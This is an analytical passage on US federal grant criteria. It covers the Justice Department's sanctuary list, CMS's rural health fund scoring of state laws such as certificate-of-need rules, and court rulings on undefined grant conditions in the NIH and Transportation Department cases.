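On August 5 the Justice Department published a replacement list of 35 jurisdictions, according to CBS News' *Justice Department publishes list of 35 "sanctuary" jurisdictions*. The Justice Department's *U.S. Sanctuary Jurisdiction List Following Executive Order 14287* gives nine characteristics of a sanctuary jurisdiction, including refusing detainers unless a judge has signed a warrant, restricting ICE's access to people in jail, and barring the use of local money for immigration enforcement. The department said it had reviewed documented laws, ordinances and executive directives, and promised each place a chance to respond.

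These changes fixed much of what had gone wrong in May. The list was short enough to check, most of the places on it were well-known sanctuary places, and a city could guess which of its laws had put it there. The department also offered to help places that wanted to come off the list, and pointed to Louisville, Kentucky, which had agreed to change its policy. The latest version, dated October 31, 2025, was down to 33 places.

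Some of the old vagueness remained. The department introduced the nine items with the word "include", so there may be others, and it did not say how many a place must meet or which ones applied to each place. It said the listed policies "materially impede" federal enforcement, yet one item covers any law that limits local cooperation with ICE at all. The Washington Times (2025) read the shorter list as an attempt to separate active obstruction from non-cooperation. The choice of places may support that reading, but the written characteristics don't make that distinction. Another item counts health care, legal aid and housing help for immigrants without legal status, which has little to do with whether a jail hands someone over to ICE.

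The chance to respond was also more limited than a hearing. Attorney General Bondi (2025) wrote to one California jurisdiction asking it to reply by August 19, confirm its commitment to federal law and identify steps to eliminate the policies she objected to. She did not ask whether the listing was correct. She also wrote that the letter was not "final agency action". Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts can generally review only final decisions, so a place could come under pressure to change its law before it had a decision it could challenge in court under that act.

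### Cutting off the money

The August list included no grants or amounts. Sullivan (2025), in the Associated Press report *Justice Department releases new list of so-called sanctuary jurisdictions*, found no sign of new consequences for the listed places. Bondi spoke of lawsuits, and her department had already sued many of those places.

A court had by then limited what agencies could do with the label. San Francisco and other local governments had sued over two earlier Trump orders, from January and February 2025, that were also meant to cut off money to sanctuary jurisdictions. In *San Francisco v. Trump*, Judge William Orrick, of the federal district court in Northern California, issued a preliminary injunction on April 24, four days before Trump signed the order calling for a list. Orrick found that the plaintiffs were likely to show that the earlier orders were unconstitutional and that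 losing the money would do them irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York, California Cities Sue Over Trump’s Funding Demands*. One of his reasons was that Congress, not the president, decides what conditions come with federal money, an argument New York, Portland and Seattle had made in 2020 without getting a ruling.

After the April order, Orrick made clear that the injunction also covered later orders posing the same threat. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *EO 14287* lists this ruling, dated May 9, among the court actions on the policy. The injunction was preliminary, and it protected the governments that had sued, not every place that might appear on a list.

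Agencies could also pursue the same aim without a list, by attaching conditions to grants. California localities sued over emergency grant terms that required applicants to agree to cooperate with ICE, and a Rhode Island court ruled against the immigration conditions that the Transportation Department had attached. Because every applicant must make the same promise, the agency does not have to decide which places count as sanctuaries.

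In early 2026 OMB, again directed by Vought, began reviewing federal money going to Democratic states, according to Newser's *Administration to Review Funding to Democratic States*. The review resembled the spending reports he had demanded in 2020, and Democrats in Congress expected cuts to follow. The administration had already cited fraud concerns in cutting $10 billion in child care and social services money for five Democratic states. During the government shutdown of autumn 2025, it had also tried to cancel $8 billion in clean-energy grants to 16 Democratic states. A federal judge ruled that cancellation unlawful, noting that the administration freely admitted basing it largely on whether the states had backed Trump in 2024.

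## Rural health money scored on state regulation, 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, a month after the Justice Department published its second sanctuary list, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) invited all 50 states to apply for money that would depend partly on their health laws. CMS runs the government's main health insurance programs, and that July Congress had created the Rural Health Transformation Program, which gives it $50 billion to spend on rural health care over five years. This time the agency published its scoring method before anyone applied. The 124-page funding notice, CMS's *Rural Health Transformation Program* (2025), gives the weight of every factor, the outside ratings that CMS uses and worked examples of the arithmetic.

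### How the money divides

CMS awards $10 billion a year, and only states can receive it. CMS divides half of the money equally among the states whose applications it approves. It approved all 50, so each state gets $100 million a year from that half regardless of its laws.

CMS divides the other $5 billion by score. Half of the score comes from facts a governor can do little to change, such as the size of the state's rural population, its share of the country's rural clinics and hospitals, and its land area. CMS measured these once, in late 2025. The other half, called the technical score, covers the quality of the projects a state proposes, some data on its existing services, and its laws. CMS recalculates the technical score every year but keeps the weights fixed for all five years.

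Eight items in the technical score grade state law or policy:

| Item | Share of the scored money | What earns full marks | Who supplies the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food benefits | 3.75% | Federal approval to stop people buying items such as soda or candy with SNAP, the food-aid programme for people on low incomes | Federal and state records |
| Remote care | 1.88% | Medicaid payment for video visits and remote monitoring, and easier licensing for clinicians elsewhere | Center for Connected Health Policy |
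| Certificate of need | 1.75% | No state approval required for new facilities | Cicero Institute |
| Licensing compacts | 1.75% | Full membership of five agreements that let clinicians work across state lines | The compacts' membership records |
| Scope of practice | 1.75% | Wide powers for physician assistants, nurse practitioners, pharmacists and dental hygienists | Two professional associations, the Cicero Institute and a research centre |
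| Short-term insurance | 1.75% | No limits on these plans beyond the federal ones | The state |
| Nutrition training | 1.75% | A rule that doctors' continuing education must cover nutrition | The state |
| School fitness | 0.94% | A rule that schools must hold the Presidential Fitness Test | The state |

Together these items account for 15.3 per cent of the scored money, or about $766 million a year, which is a little under 8 per cent of the whole programme. The last two items began to count only in the second year.

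### From a hospital law to a dollar amount

A certificate-of-need law requires a health provider to prove that a community needs a new facility or service before the state allows it. In Tennessee, for example, the hospital operator TriStar Health got state approval in 2024 for a hospital it plans to build in Spring Hill (Jones 2026, *Trump Dangles Rural Health Dollars To Push States To Change Hospital Laws*). More than 30 states have some form of the rule, which was meant to restrain costs and monopolies.

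CMS thinks the laws do the opposite. In the notice it calls them an "additional expense and burden on rural facilities" and argues that they protect established providers, keep out new ones and leave rural areas short of places to get care.

CMS took its ratings of these laws from "A Policymaking Playbook for Certificate of Need Repeal", a 2024 report by the Cicero Institute, a policy group that favours repeal. Cicero's researchers checked every state's statutes as of January 1, 2024, for approval rules in nine categories, including inpatient hospitals, outpatient clinics, long-term care and imaging. Scores ranged from 0 for a state with no barriers to 100 for a state with barriers in every category.

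CMS then reversed the scale and divided it into five bands. A state that Cicero scored at 100 gets 0 points. A score of 80 to 99 earns 25 points, 45 to 79 earns 50, and 1 to 44 earns 75. A state with no such laws gets 100 points.

This factor has a weight of 1.75 per cent, so it governs about $87.5 million of the $5 billion each year. CMS divides that sum in proportion to the states' points:

*A state's money = $87.5 million × its points ÷ the points of all states added together*

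The dollar value of a state's grade therefore depends on every other state's grade. Suppose the other 49 states average 50 points, for a total of 2,450. A state that requires approval for everything has 0 points and gets nothing from this factor. If it repealed all such laws, it would have 100 points out of 2,550 and get about $3.4 million a year, or $17 million over five years. If the other states averaged 75 points, the same change would bring it about $2.3 million a year.

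That is small compared with the $100 million that every state gets automatically. But across all eight items, a state with no points would get roughly $30 million a year less than a state with full marks, again assuming a 50-point average.

Because the pool is fixed, one state's gain reduces the other states' shares. If all 50 states repealed their certificate-of-need laws, each would get $1.75 million a year from this factor, about half of what a state with no such law gets when the other states average 50 points. The scoring bands also distort the incentive to repeal. A state that Cicero scored at 45 could gain 25 points by dropping a single approval rule, but a state at 44 would gain nothing unless it abolished all of its rules.

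### Points for promises

States had less than seven weeks between CMS's first webinar on September 19, 2025, and the application deadline on November 5, too little time for most legislatures to repeal anything. CMS therefore gives a state half of the extra points for promising a change and full points once the state makes it. States have until the end of 2027 to make most changes, and until the end of 2028 for those on nutrition training and the fitness test.

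In CMS's worked example on licensing compacts, a state that acts just before the deadline gets half credit for three years and full credit for the last two. Applied to the hospital example, a state with the strictest rating that promised full repeal would get $1.75 million a year for three years and $3.4 million a year for two, or about $12 million in all. If its legislature refused, the state would first have 90 days to fix the problem. It would then drop back to 0 points, and CMS would recover the $5.25 million already paid based on the promise. The recovered money would go to the Treasury.

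The penalty for a broken promise is thus about equal to the gain from making it, which gives states a reason to promise more than they can deliver. The main deterrent is that a state may have to repay money it has already spent on rural clinics. A governor had to endorse each application, but only the legislature can repeal a statute. If lawmakers refuse, the state has to repay money awarded for a commitment they did not make.

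Some items give points for bills that have not passed. A state outside the nurse licensing compact, for example, gets 50 out of 100 points for that compact while a bill to join is pending. Since the nurse compact makes up a fifth of the compact score, filing the bill could bring the state about $350,000 a year, on the same assumption as before, without changing who may practise.

### The awards

All 50 states applied and received awards. The first awards averaged $200 million and ranged from $147 million to $281 million, HHS announced on December 29, 2025, in *CMS Announces $50 Billion in Awards to Strengthen Rural Health*. Texas and Alaska received the most and New Jersey and Connecticut the least, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Rural Health Transformation Program awards announced*.

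Excluding the equal $100 million that each state received, the scored part ranged from $47 million in New Jersey to $181 million in Texas. A state with full marks on all eight legal items would get only about $30 million more than a state with no points on them, so geography and the quality of the applications must account for most of the $134 million gap.

CMS had promised to announce the second year's amounts by October 31, 2026. It then told states that it needed more time, and state leaders who had already begun spending their first awards did not know how much they would get next (Tribble, Zionts and Sable-Smith, 2026, *Trump Administration Delays Awards Slated To Improve Rural America's Health*). CMS announced the amounts on November 9. Alaska got $272.7 million, California $231.1 million and Connecticut $153.7 million.

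The awards came to less than $100 per rural resident in twelve states and more than $500 in eight, according to *Second-Year Rural Health Fund Awards Per Rural Resident Continue to Vary Widely* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. A large gap is almost inevitable because the equal shares give a state with few rural residents the same $100 million as one with millions. This equal split matters more to rural patients than CMS's use of certificate-of-need ratings.

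### What states did for the points

In its briefing *Key Elements of the CMS Notice of Funding Opportunity* (2025), the West Virginia Governor's Office pointed out that states could earn conditional points upfront with existing or new policies, such as licensing compacts and food-benefit waivers.

Six states indicated in their applications that they planned to revisit their certificate-of-need laws, according to Jones, so most of the 30 or more states with such laws did not offer to change them. A few million dollars a year may not have been enough to persuade states to take on the hospitals that benefit from the rules. Legislators in several states were already pushing for repeal before the programme existed, and the laws had faced criticism under presidents of both parties. Jones reports that the funding forced states to confront the question quickly, which is plausible, but a repeal in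 2026 or 2027 won't by itself show that the money caused it.

Tennessee, which is gradually dismantling its approval process, has exposed an ambiguity in the scheme's deadline. It told CMS that it would make changes by the start of 2027, but the law it passed requires state approval for new acute care hospitals until July 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Tennessee's Hospital Rule Changes Trail Its Federal Grant Pledge* (2026). CMS requires states to "finalize" their policy actions by the end of 2027. If passing a law is enough, Tennessee may keep its points. But in its *Rural Health Transformation (RHT) Program Scoring Calculation Fact Sheet*, the National Rural Health Association, the main lobby for rural providers, takes the rule to mean that a state must implement the policy by then, which would make the hospital exemption two and a half years late.

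In its notice, CMS gives a state 75 points for passing a nutrition training requirement and 100 only when the requirement is in force. CMS could have made the same distinction for certificate of need but didn't, so an official will have to decide whether Tennessee met its commitment, even though the formula is published.

### Checking a grade and contesting it

States could check much of the scoring themselves. CMS asked each state to describe its current policy on every legal item, and said it would use the outside ratings if a state did not. Cicero's ratings were 22 months old by the application deadline, and a state that had since changed its law could correct the record before CMS awarded any money. Huntington Beach had no chance to do this before the government put it on the May 2025 sanctuary list.

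The programme's statute bars administrative and judicial review of the amounts that CMS awards, withholds or recovers. If CMS rejected a state's account of its own law, or ruled that a promise had lapsed, the state could object to CMS but could not appeal the amount. The published formula therefore protects states better against careless errors than against an agency that insists on its own interpretation.

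A state also cannot work out its award from its own score, because the formula requires every other state's score. Cicero published its ratings for all 50 states, but the totals also depend on the promises in 50 applications and on how reviewers judged hundreds of projects. After the second-year delay, 18 Democrats in Congress complained in a letter to CMS head Mehmet Oz about an "alarming lack of public transparency" (Tribble, 2026, *Democrats Demand Answers From Oz After Delay in $50B Rural Health Awards*).

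### Who decides what counts as a good law

CMS used several ratings from groups with an interest in the policies they rate. Cicero campaigns for the repeal of the laws it rates. For scope of practice, CMS used maps by the national associations of physician assistants and nurse practitioners, whose members gain when states give them more independence. The physician assistants' association labels the most permissive states "optimal".

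A rater with a stake in the result can still be accurate. Anyone can check Cicero's count by reading state statutes to see, for example, whether a new imaging centre needs approval. Bias is more likely to lie in what the scale measures. Cicero counts the kinds of facility that need approval, so two states whose statutes cover the same categories get the same score, even if one approves nearly every application and the other rejects half. The scale also treats fewer rules as better, down to zero. HUD's 2004 definition of a housing barrier, by contrast, exempted rules whose health or safety benefits justified the cost.

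CMS's view of these laws has some support. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reviewed almost 130 studies of them and reached a strongly critical conclusion, according to Parduhn (2026), in *New Cato report excoriates certificate of need laws*. Cato is hardly neutral about regulation, but a literature that large is better support than most burden criteria have had. The finding may not hold for a small rural hospital, however, and a single national scale cannot allow for the difference. Such a hospital may depend on a few profitable services to pay for its emergency room and could lose them to a new surgery centre nearby.

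The criterion is also only loosely linked to what the grant pays for. States may not spend the programme's money on new construction, so CMS is rewarding them for making it easier to open facilities that the grant cannot fund. Certificate-of-need laws can also cover services and equipment, and the link is closer for equipment because states can spend the money on it.

The score for short-term insurance depends even more on a policy judgment. These plans are cheaper than ordinary health insurance, and CMS argues that they could help rural areas, where about 18 per cent of adults are uninsured. Many states restrict them because they can exclude existing illnesses and leave patients with large bills. A state gets 100 points if its limits go no further than the latest federal guidance and 0 if they do. If the federal government loosened its limits, a state that had matched them could fall from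 100 to 0 without changing its law.

Three of the eight items reward states for adding rules. CMS gives points for restricting what people can buy with food benefits, requiring doctors to study nutrition and making schools hold a fitness test that President Trump revived by executive order. These items carry 6.4 per cent of the scored money, compared with 7 per cent for certificate of need, compacts, scope of practice and short-term insurance combined. The food-benefit item carries more than twice the weight of certificate of need. CMS justifies the three added rules by citing high rates of obesity, diabetes and heart disease in rural areas, which is a reasonable health argument. But a compulsory nutrition course takes up a doctor's time just as an approval form takes up a hospital's. CMS is scoring agreement with the administration's health policy, of which lighter regulation is only one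 part.

### CMS's defence

CMS's main defence is that the legal items are optional. In the notice, it argues that they cost no grant money and make the funded projects more effective. Announcing the second awards in *Trump Administration Announces $10 Billion in Second Year of Rural Health Transformation* (2026), CMS again pointed to state choice, describing states as designing strategies to suit their own communities. It also defended the annual review as holding states accountable for taxpayers' money, and named the fitness test and nutrition training among the policies that had affected the awards.

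Oz had presented the programme as a set of "bold, creative plans" led by states, but Tribble and Zionts (2026) report in *Backed by Threat of Clawbacks, Feds Wield Tight Grip* that federal officials controlled where and how states spent the money as they began carrying out their plans. CMS can recover money for failures other than a broken legislative promise, including spending on activities it has not approved.

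States also had a strong reason to apply, because the law that created the fund cut federal Medicaid spending. Vermont was among the states worried that the new money would not make up for the loss, according to KFF Health News' *All 50 States Receive Large Chunks Of $50B Rural Health Fund*. Still, CMS is right that a state could ignore all eight legal items and stay in the programme. It would keep its $100 million a year, its points for rural need and whatever its projects earned, but would give up perhaps $30 million a year.

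## How courts review undefined grant criteria

Congress barred courts from reviewing the amounts that CMS awards under the rural health programme, but most grant statutes have no such bar. If an agency refuses a state money because it considers the state's laws burdensome, the state can often challenge the refusal in federal court. In 2025, trial judges ruled against the government in cases over two similarly loose terms, "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) in medical research grants and "cooperation" with immigration officers in transport grants. The Supreme Court then let the government keep withholding the research money.

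### "DEI" at the National Institutes of Health

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the main federal funder of medical research. In January 2025 Trump signed three executive orders directing agencies to end diversity programmes, stop funding the promotion of "gender ideology" and remove references to DEI from their grant procedures. The next month NIH's acting director, Matthew Memoli, told staff that the agency would no longer support "low-value and off-mission research programs", including studies based on DEI and gender identity. Neither he nor the health department, which oversees NIH, defined those terms.

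NIH then ended hundreds of grants by form letter. Judge Julie Rikelman described the process in *American Public Health Association v. National Institutes of Health*, a July 2025 opinion of the First Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers most of New England. A staff member of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting team, had written the template, which had a space for the reason and a list of reasons to choose from: "China", "DEI" and "Transgender issues". Officials later added others, including vaccine hesitancy, COVID, climate change and "Influencing Public Opinion", and staff had to use the list. The NIH official who signed the letters testified that she had written none of the language and did not know whether anyone had checked that a grant met the criteria in its letter. When the DOGE staff member sent Memoli one list of grants to end, he approved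 it within two minutes.

Researchers, a union, two health organisations and 16 states sued. After a trial, Judge William Young of the federal court in Massachusetts ruled on July 2, 2025 that the directives and the terminations were unlawful (Young (2025), in *Findings of Fact, Rulings of Law, and Order*).

Young applied the arbitrary-and-capricious test. Its classic statement is in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), in which the Supreme Court rejected the withdrawal of a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, partly because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone. Under that ruling, an agency must examine the relevant data and explain its decision, including a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". The agency's decision fails the test if the agency relies on factors Congress did not intend it to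 consider, ignores an important aspect of the problem, offers an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or reaches a conclusion too implausible to reflect expertise or a difference of opinion.

Without a definition of DEI, NIH had no facts to connect to its choices. Neither an official nor the researcher could show whether a study of heart disease in Black women was a DEI study. Young called the government's conduct "breathtakingly arbitrary and capricious" and concluded that the missing definition let it end any grant for any reason. He also found the reasoning circular because, in effect, NIH treated a study as worthless if it fell into a forbidden category, and treated the category as forbidden because Memoli had called such studies worthless.

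Young found other faults besides the lack of a definition. There was no evidence for Memoli's claim that these studies did not improve health, no NIH scientist had helped to choose the grants, and nobody appeared to have reviewed them individually. Young also found racial discrimination in the selection. The case is therefore weaker authority against undefined terms than it first appears. An agency that used a loose term but had specialists assess each grant and record their reasons would have a much better defence.

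NIH also had to justify changing its policy. The rule comes from *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), in which the Supreme Court allowed the Federal Communications Commission to start penalising broadcasters for isolated swear words that it had previously tolerated. An agency must acknowledge the change, show that the statute permits the new policy and give good reasons for it. It does not have to prove that the new policy is better than the old one, but it must give a more detailed justification if the new policy rests on findings that contradict its earlier ones, or if people rely heavily on the old policy.

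NIH's grantees had hired staff and enrolled patients in trials, relying on their awards. The government's evidence that it had considered this reliance was a sentence in a termination letter saying that a university "may request funds" to protect patients and animals while it shut a project down. The First Circuit found that inadequate when it refused to suspend Young's ruling. A state could make a similar argument if an agency introduced a burden criterion halfway through a construction project, but the argument would be much weaker in a new competition, before any grants had been awarded.

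The government's broadest defence was that courts could not review the terminations. It relied on *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), which arose when the Indian Health Service closed a programme for disabled children. The Supreme Court held that an agency's division of a lump sum from Congress is generally beyond review. The First Circuit replied that Congress can limit an agency's choices by statute, and had done so for NIH by directing it to pursue particular kinds of research, including research on minority health. NIH's regulations also listed the only grounds on which it could end a grant on its own initiative, so a judge could compare the terminations with both the statutes and the regulations. If Congress gives an agency money for only a general purpose, a state may have no text to rely on, and *Lincoln* becomes a serious obstacle.

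### Guidance in one court, money in another

On August 21, 2025, the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to let NIH proceed with terminating $783 million in grants, and a different 5–4 majority left in place Young's ruling against the guidance behind the terminations, according to Howe in SCOTUSblog. Justice Amy Coney Barrett cast the deciding vote on both questions, because four of the other justices would have granted the government's full request and four would have denied it entirely.

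The split comes from two statutes. The Administrative Procedure Act lets people sue the government in an ordinary federal court for almost any order except money damages. The Tucker Act sends claims based on a contract with the government to the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but has little power to strike down a policy. In the Supreme Court's *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association* (2025), the majority held that Young probably lacked jurisdiction to undo the terminations, because an order restoring a grant is in substance an order to pay on a contract. Barrett treated the challenge to the guidance as a separate matter, even though the guidance had led directly to the terminations, as the states emphasised in the Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Plaintiffs Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2025). Chief Justice John Roberts disagreed, reasoning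 that a judge who could strike down the guidance could also undo the resulting terminations.

This was an emergency order, and the Court did not decide whether a ban on undefined "DEI" research was lawful. Lower courts have followed the division anyway. In January 2026 the First Circuit used it to uphold a ruling against NIH's cap on overhead payments to universities, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *First Circuit Affirms a Lower Court Decision Permanently Vacating and Prohibiting NIH* (2026). In August the First Circuit ruled that agencies could not impose blanket freezes on Biden-era grant programmes worth tens of billions of dollars, but that judges could not order the agencies to pay. By then the agencies had terminated some of the grants, as Guillén (2026) reported in *Appeals court blocks Trump's mass freeze on Biden-era grants*.

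The timing of a lawsuit therefore affects which court can hear it. A state that challenges a burden criterion when the agency announces it, before signing an award, can ask a federal district court to strike it down. If the state waits until the agency cancels its grant, it will probably have to claim the money in the Court of Federal Claims. Even if the state wins early, the agency only has to decide its application without the unlawful criterion, and may find another reason to refuse.

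The division also gives officials a reason not to write down their criteria, since a court cannot strike down guidance that does not exist. Law360's *1st Circ. Hints Trump Admin Sought To Skirt Review Of Cuts* reports that, at a 2026 hearing about programmes closed after a Trump order, First Circuit judges repeatedly suggested that the administration had deliberately withheld written guidance to avoid review. The boundary is still in dispute. Law360's *1st Circ. Doubts Harvard Grant Fight Belongs In Claims Court* reports that judges on the same court seemed inclined to accept that Harvard had filed its challenge to a freeze of more than $2 billion in the right court.

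The First Circuit heard the government's appeal in the original NIH case on January 6, 2026. The government argued that new guidance and a partial settlement reached the week before had left nothing to decide, but the judges appeared to doubt it (Law360's *American Public Health Association v. National Institutes of Health*). The case page of the American Civil Liberties Union, which represents the researchers, lists no ruling on that appeal (*APHA v. NIH*).

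NIH now faces a second lawsuit, a proposed class action filed in September 2026, over a more precise test. Researchers allege that NIH uses software to search grants and applications for 235 disfavoured terms, including "gender", "equity" and "diverse", and makes researchers remove them or lose funding. One plaintiff, a Stanford surgeon who has studied sexual harassment for 15 years, says she had to describe her work without the word "sexual". In the ACLU's *Complaint* (2026), the researchers accept that the government may set funding priorities, but argue that it may not use grants to silence viewpoints or screen grants without explanation.

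If the allegations are true, NIH has replaced an undefined category with one that anyone with the list could check. That would resolve the complaint about vagueness but would not satisfy *State Farm*, because "diverse" can describe bacteria as easily as people, and its presence in an application doesn't show whether the research is worth funding. A burden criterion could fail in the same way if an agency simply counted the AI laws in each state.

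### Immigration conditions on transport money

The transport case is closer to a dispute over state AI laws, because the applicants were states and the government objected to their policies. In April 2025 Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy wrote to all recipients of his department's funding that they must cooperate with ICE. The department began adding this demand to its grant terms. In the Federal Railroad Administration's version, a recipient promised to help federal officials enforce federal law, and the term specified that this meant "cooperating with and not impeding" ICE.

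Twenty states sued in May, before signing any agreement that contained the term, and Kentucky and the District of Columbia later joined them. On November 4, 2025, Chief Judge John McConnell of the federal court in Rhode Island ruled for the states on every ground they raised (McConnell 2025, *Memorandum and Order*).

Suing early helped the states. The department argued that the case belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, but McConnell held that there was no contract to enforce because the states had not yet signed the agreements containing the disputed term. The department also argued that its decision would not be final, and so a court could not review it, until it denied or delayed a state's money. McConnell held that adding the term to all its agreements was final enough, because each state already had to accept it or give up billions of dollars.

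On the merits, McConnell began with the department's authority. The department cited the broad aims in its governing statute, such as the general welfare, economic growth and security, and the lack of explicit limits on its grant terms. It argued that it could therefore impose any condition it reasonably thought would advance those aims. Duffy had also claimed that states refusing to cooperate made the transport system less safe.

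McConnell found no sign that Congress had given the department so much power. Some transport statutes list the factors for choosing grant recipients and end with a catch-all. One rail programme's list includes past performance, technical ratings and private investment, and ends with any other factor the secretary considers "relevant to the successful delivery of the project". McConnell read catch-alls like this as covering only factors related to the rest of the list or to the aims of the programme. He also followed *City of Providence v. Barr* (2020), in which the First Circuit had stopped the Justice Department from attaching similar immigration conditions to police grants.

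McConnell ruled that the condition was arbitrary mainly because he had just decided that Congress did not intend the department to consider immigration, and *State Farm* bars agencies from relying on such factors. He also gave some weight to the arguments that the department had ignored the states' reliance on the money and had not made clear how much cooperation it wanted. The department mainly replied that the condition only required recipients to obey existing law. McConnell rejected that because federal law does not require states to help with civil immigration enforcement, and the condition plainly did.

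### Clear notice, relatedness and coercion

McConnell also considered the Spending Clause, though he did not have to. The Supreme Court had set limits on the conditions Congress can attach to grants, and McConnell saw no reason to apply looser limits to an agency.

The notice rule comes from *Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman* (1981). Residents of a Pennsylvania institution for people with intellectual disabilities claimed a right to better treatment under a statute that gave money to states. The Court held that Congress had not made that right a condition of the money. Congress must state any condition unambiguously, so that states can knowingly decide whether to accept it. McConnell thought the immigration term was probably too ambiguous to meet this test, partly because the department kept saying that it was narrower than its wording. "Burdensome" alone would be similarly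 ambiguous, since a state that agreed not to enforce burdensome laws would not know which laws that covered.

The relatedness requirement comes from *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987). Congress had told states to set the drinking age at 21 or lose 5 per cent of certain highway funds. The Court said a condition might be illegitimate if it was unrelated to the federal interest in the particular programme. It upheld this one because safe travel between states was a main purpose of the highway money, and young people were driving across state lines to drink where the age was lower. That is a fairly generous reading of relatedness. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor dissented, arguing that a general drinking age was too loosely connected to building highways. McConnell found no reasonable relationship between civil immigration enforcement and transport projects.

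*Dole* also requires that the spending serve the general welfare and that the condition not induce states to act unconstitutionally, but these requirements rarely decide a case. The last limit is coercion, which the Court found in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012). Congress had expanded Medicaid and told states that they could lose all their existing Medicaid money if they refused to join the expansion. For the average state, that meant more than 10 per cent of its budget, whereas South Dakota had risked less than half of 1 per cent in *Dole*. The Court allowed the threat in *Dole* and rejected the one in *NFIB*, but did not say how large a potential loss must be to count as coercion.

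McConnell wrote that the department had added the immigration term to coerce states, but he did not compare the money at risk with state budgets, as the Supreme Court did in *NFIB*. This is the least developed part of his Spending Clause analysis, and other judges may want that comparison. For most single grants, it will favour the government. CMS's eight legal items, for example, put at most about $30 million a year at stake for each state, far less than 10 per cent of any state's budget.

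Two weeks after the ruling, McConnell confirmed that it protected the 22 plaintiffs and the local governments within them. He also ordered the department to remove the condition from its future grant agreements and to notify recipients (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. United States Department of Transportation*). The government appealed on January 2, 2026 and dropped the appeal later that month, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *DOT Terms and Conditions*. The states' victory therefore stands, but a trial judge's opinion does not bind other judges. By dropping the appeal, the government avoided an appellate ruling that would have bound every federal trial court in the First Circuit.

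### When the stated reason is not the real one

Courts can reject even a clear rule with a sensible explanation if officials invented the explanation. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had said that the 2020 census should ask about citizenship because the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The Supreme Court held that the evidence before Ross could support adding the question, but still blocked it because, as Chief Justice John Roberts wrote, the stated reason "seems to have been contrived". The record showed that Ross had decided to add the question soon after taking office and that his staff had then looked for an agency willing to request it.

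Courts ordinarily accept the reasons an agency gives and question whether they are the real ones only when there is strong evidence of bad faith. Officials may also have unstated political reasons, as long as the stated reason is real. To prove bad faith, a state would need documents or testimony showing that officials chose their targets first and judged their regulations burdensome afterwards. Trump's 2020 memorandum on "anarchist jurisdictions", which named the failing cities in advance, would have been useful evidence.

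### Why courts sometimes accept vague criteria

The leading authority for the government is *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998). After a political fight over grants for provocative art, Congress told the endowment in 1990 to consider "general standards of decency" and respect for the public's diverse beliefs and values when judging applications. Karen Finley, a performance artist, and three others argued that the wording was unconstitutionally vague and discriminated against unpopular views. The Supreme Court upheld the provision 8–1.

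O'Connor, writing for the Court, conceded that the terms were imprecise and could raise serious problems in a criminal law or a regulatory scheme. But when the government acts as a patron rather than as a sovereign, she wrote, "the consequences of imprecision are not constitutionally severe". An artist who misjudges a grant panel loses only the chance of a subsidy and does not risk prison, as they might under a criminal law. She added that the government awards many scholarships and grants for "excellence", which is no easier to define, and that a strict rule against vagueness would endanger them all.

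This makes sense, because an agency that could reward only what it had defined in advance would have to turn down unusual proposals that deserved money. Some of the questions on HUD's 2004 checklist also show how poorly a precise list can measure what it is meant to measure.

An agency can rely less on *Finley* when the applicant is a state and the criterion concerns the state's laws. Congress wrote the decency standard, so nobody disputed the endowment's statutory authority to apply it. But an agency or the president usually adds the word "burden" to grant criteria, and *Finley* does not give them authority that Congress withheld. The artists also did not claim that the endowment had failed to explain a decision, so *Finley* does not change the *State Farm* requirement that agencies give reasons for what they decide.

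States also make a different kind of vagueness claim than Finley did. Finley relied on the First Amendment's protection of speech and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process. States cannot make a due process claim, because the Supreme Court held in *South Carolina v. Katzenbach* (1966) that a state is not a "person" with due process rights. They rely instead on *Pennhurst*, which requires more clarity because a state that accepts federal money may be giving up some of its power to make law. The decency standard also applied to the art that the endowment would pay for, whereas a burden criterion applies to laws that may have nothing to do with the project.

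The patron argument is most persuasive when an agency awards points in a competition. An applicant that loses points has promised nothing, so the agency can argue that there is no grant condition to which *Pennhurst*'s requirement of clarity applies. In *City of Los Angeles v. Barr* (2019), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, accepted much of this reasoning. The Justice Department had given extra points for competitive police-hiring grants to applicants that chose to focus on illegal immigration or promised to help federal agents in their jails. A divided panel upheld the points because cities could compete without seeking them and because immigration enforcement was closely enough related to public safety.

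*Los Angeles* and *Providence* both concerned immigration and police grants, but the governments seeking the money won only in *Providence*. The main difference was the type of grant. The Justice Department was choosing among competitors in *Los Angeles*, whereas in *Providence* Congress had set a formula for the money, which left the department little room to add its own demands. An agency that wants to use "burdensome" as a criterion would therefore do best to make it a modest scoring factor in a competitive programme. The criterion is most vulnerable to legal challenge when it bars access to money that Congress has already divided among the states.

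### A record that could support "burdensome"

In the rail programme whose catch-all clause McConnell quoted, the Transportation Department might want to deduct five points out of 100 from states with "burdensome" laws. The statute lets the secretary consider other factors relevant to a project's successful delivery, so the department would need to define burden in terms of delivery. It might call a state law burdensome if the law delays rail projects by at least 180 days beyond the national median without a demonstrable safety benefit.

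The department would next need data. Suppose it collected approval dates for every rail project it had funded in the past ten years and found a national median of 200 days, against 500 in one state. If slower federal environmental reviews in that state account for 150 days of the 300-day gap, state law accounts for only the other 150. That is below the threshold, so the state should keep its five points. An official who ignored the federal share would be offering an explanation that contradicts the evidence, which *State Farm* forbids.

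The department would have to run the same calculation for every state that applied and keep the results. A judge would also check whether the department had considered the benefits of the laws and at least one milder alternative, such as asking a state to set a permit deadline for the funded project alone. Under *Fox*, the department would have to acknowledge that earlier rounds had ignored state permit laws and explain why it now thought they mattered. It could address reliance on the earlier policy by applying the deduction only to new applications.

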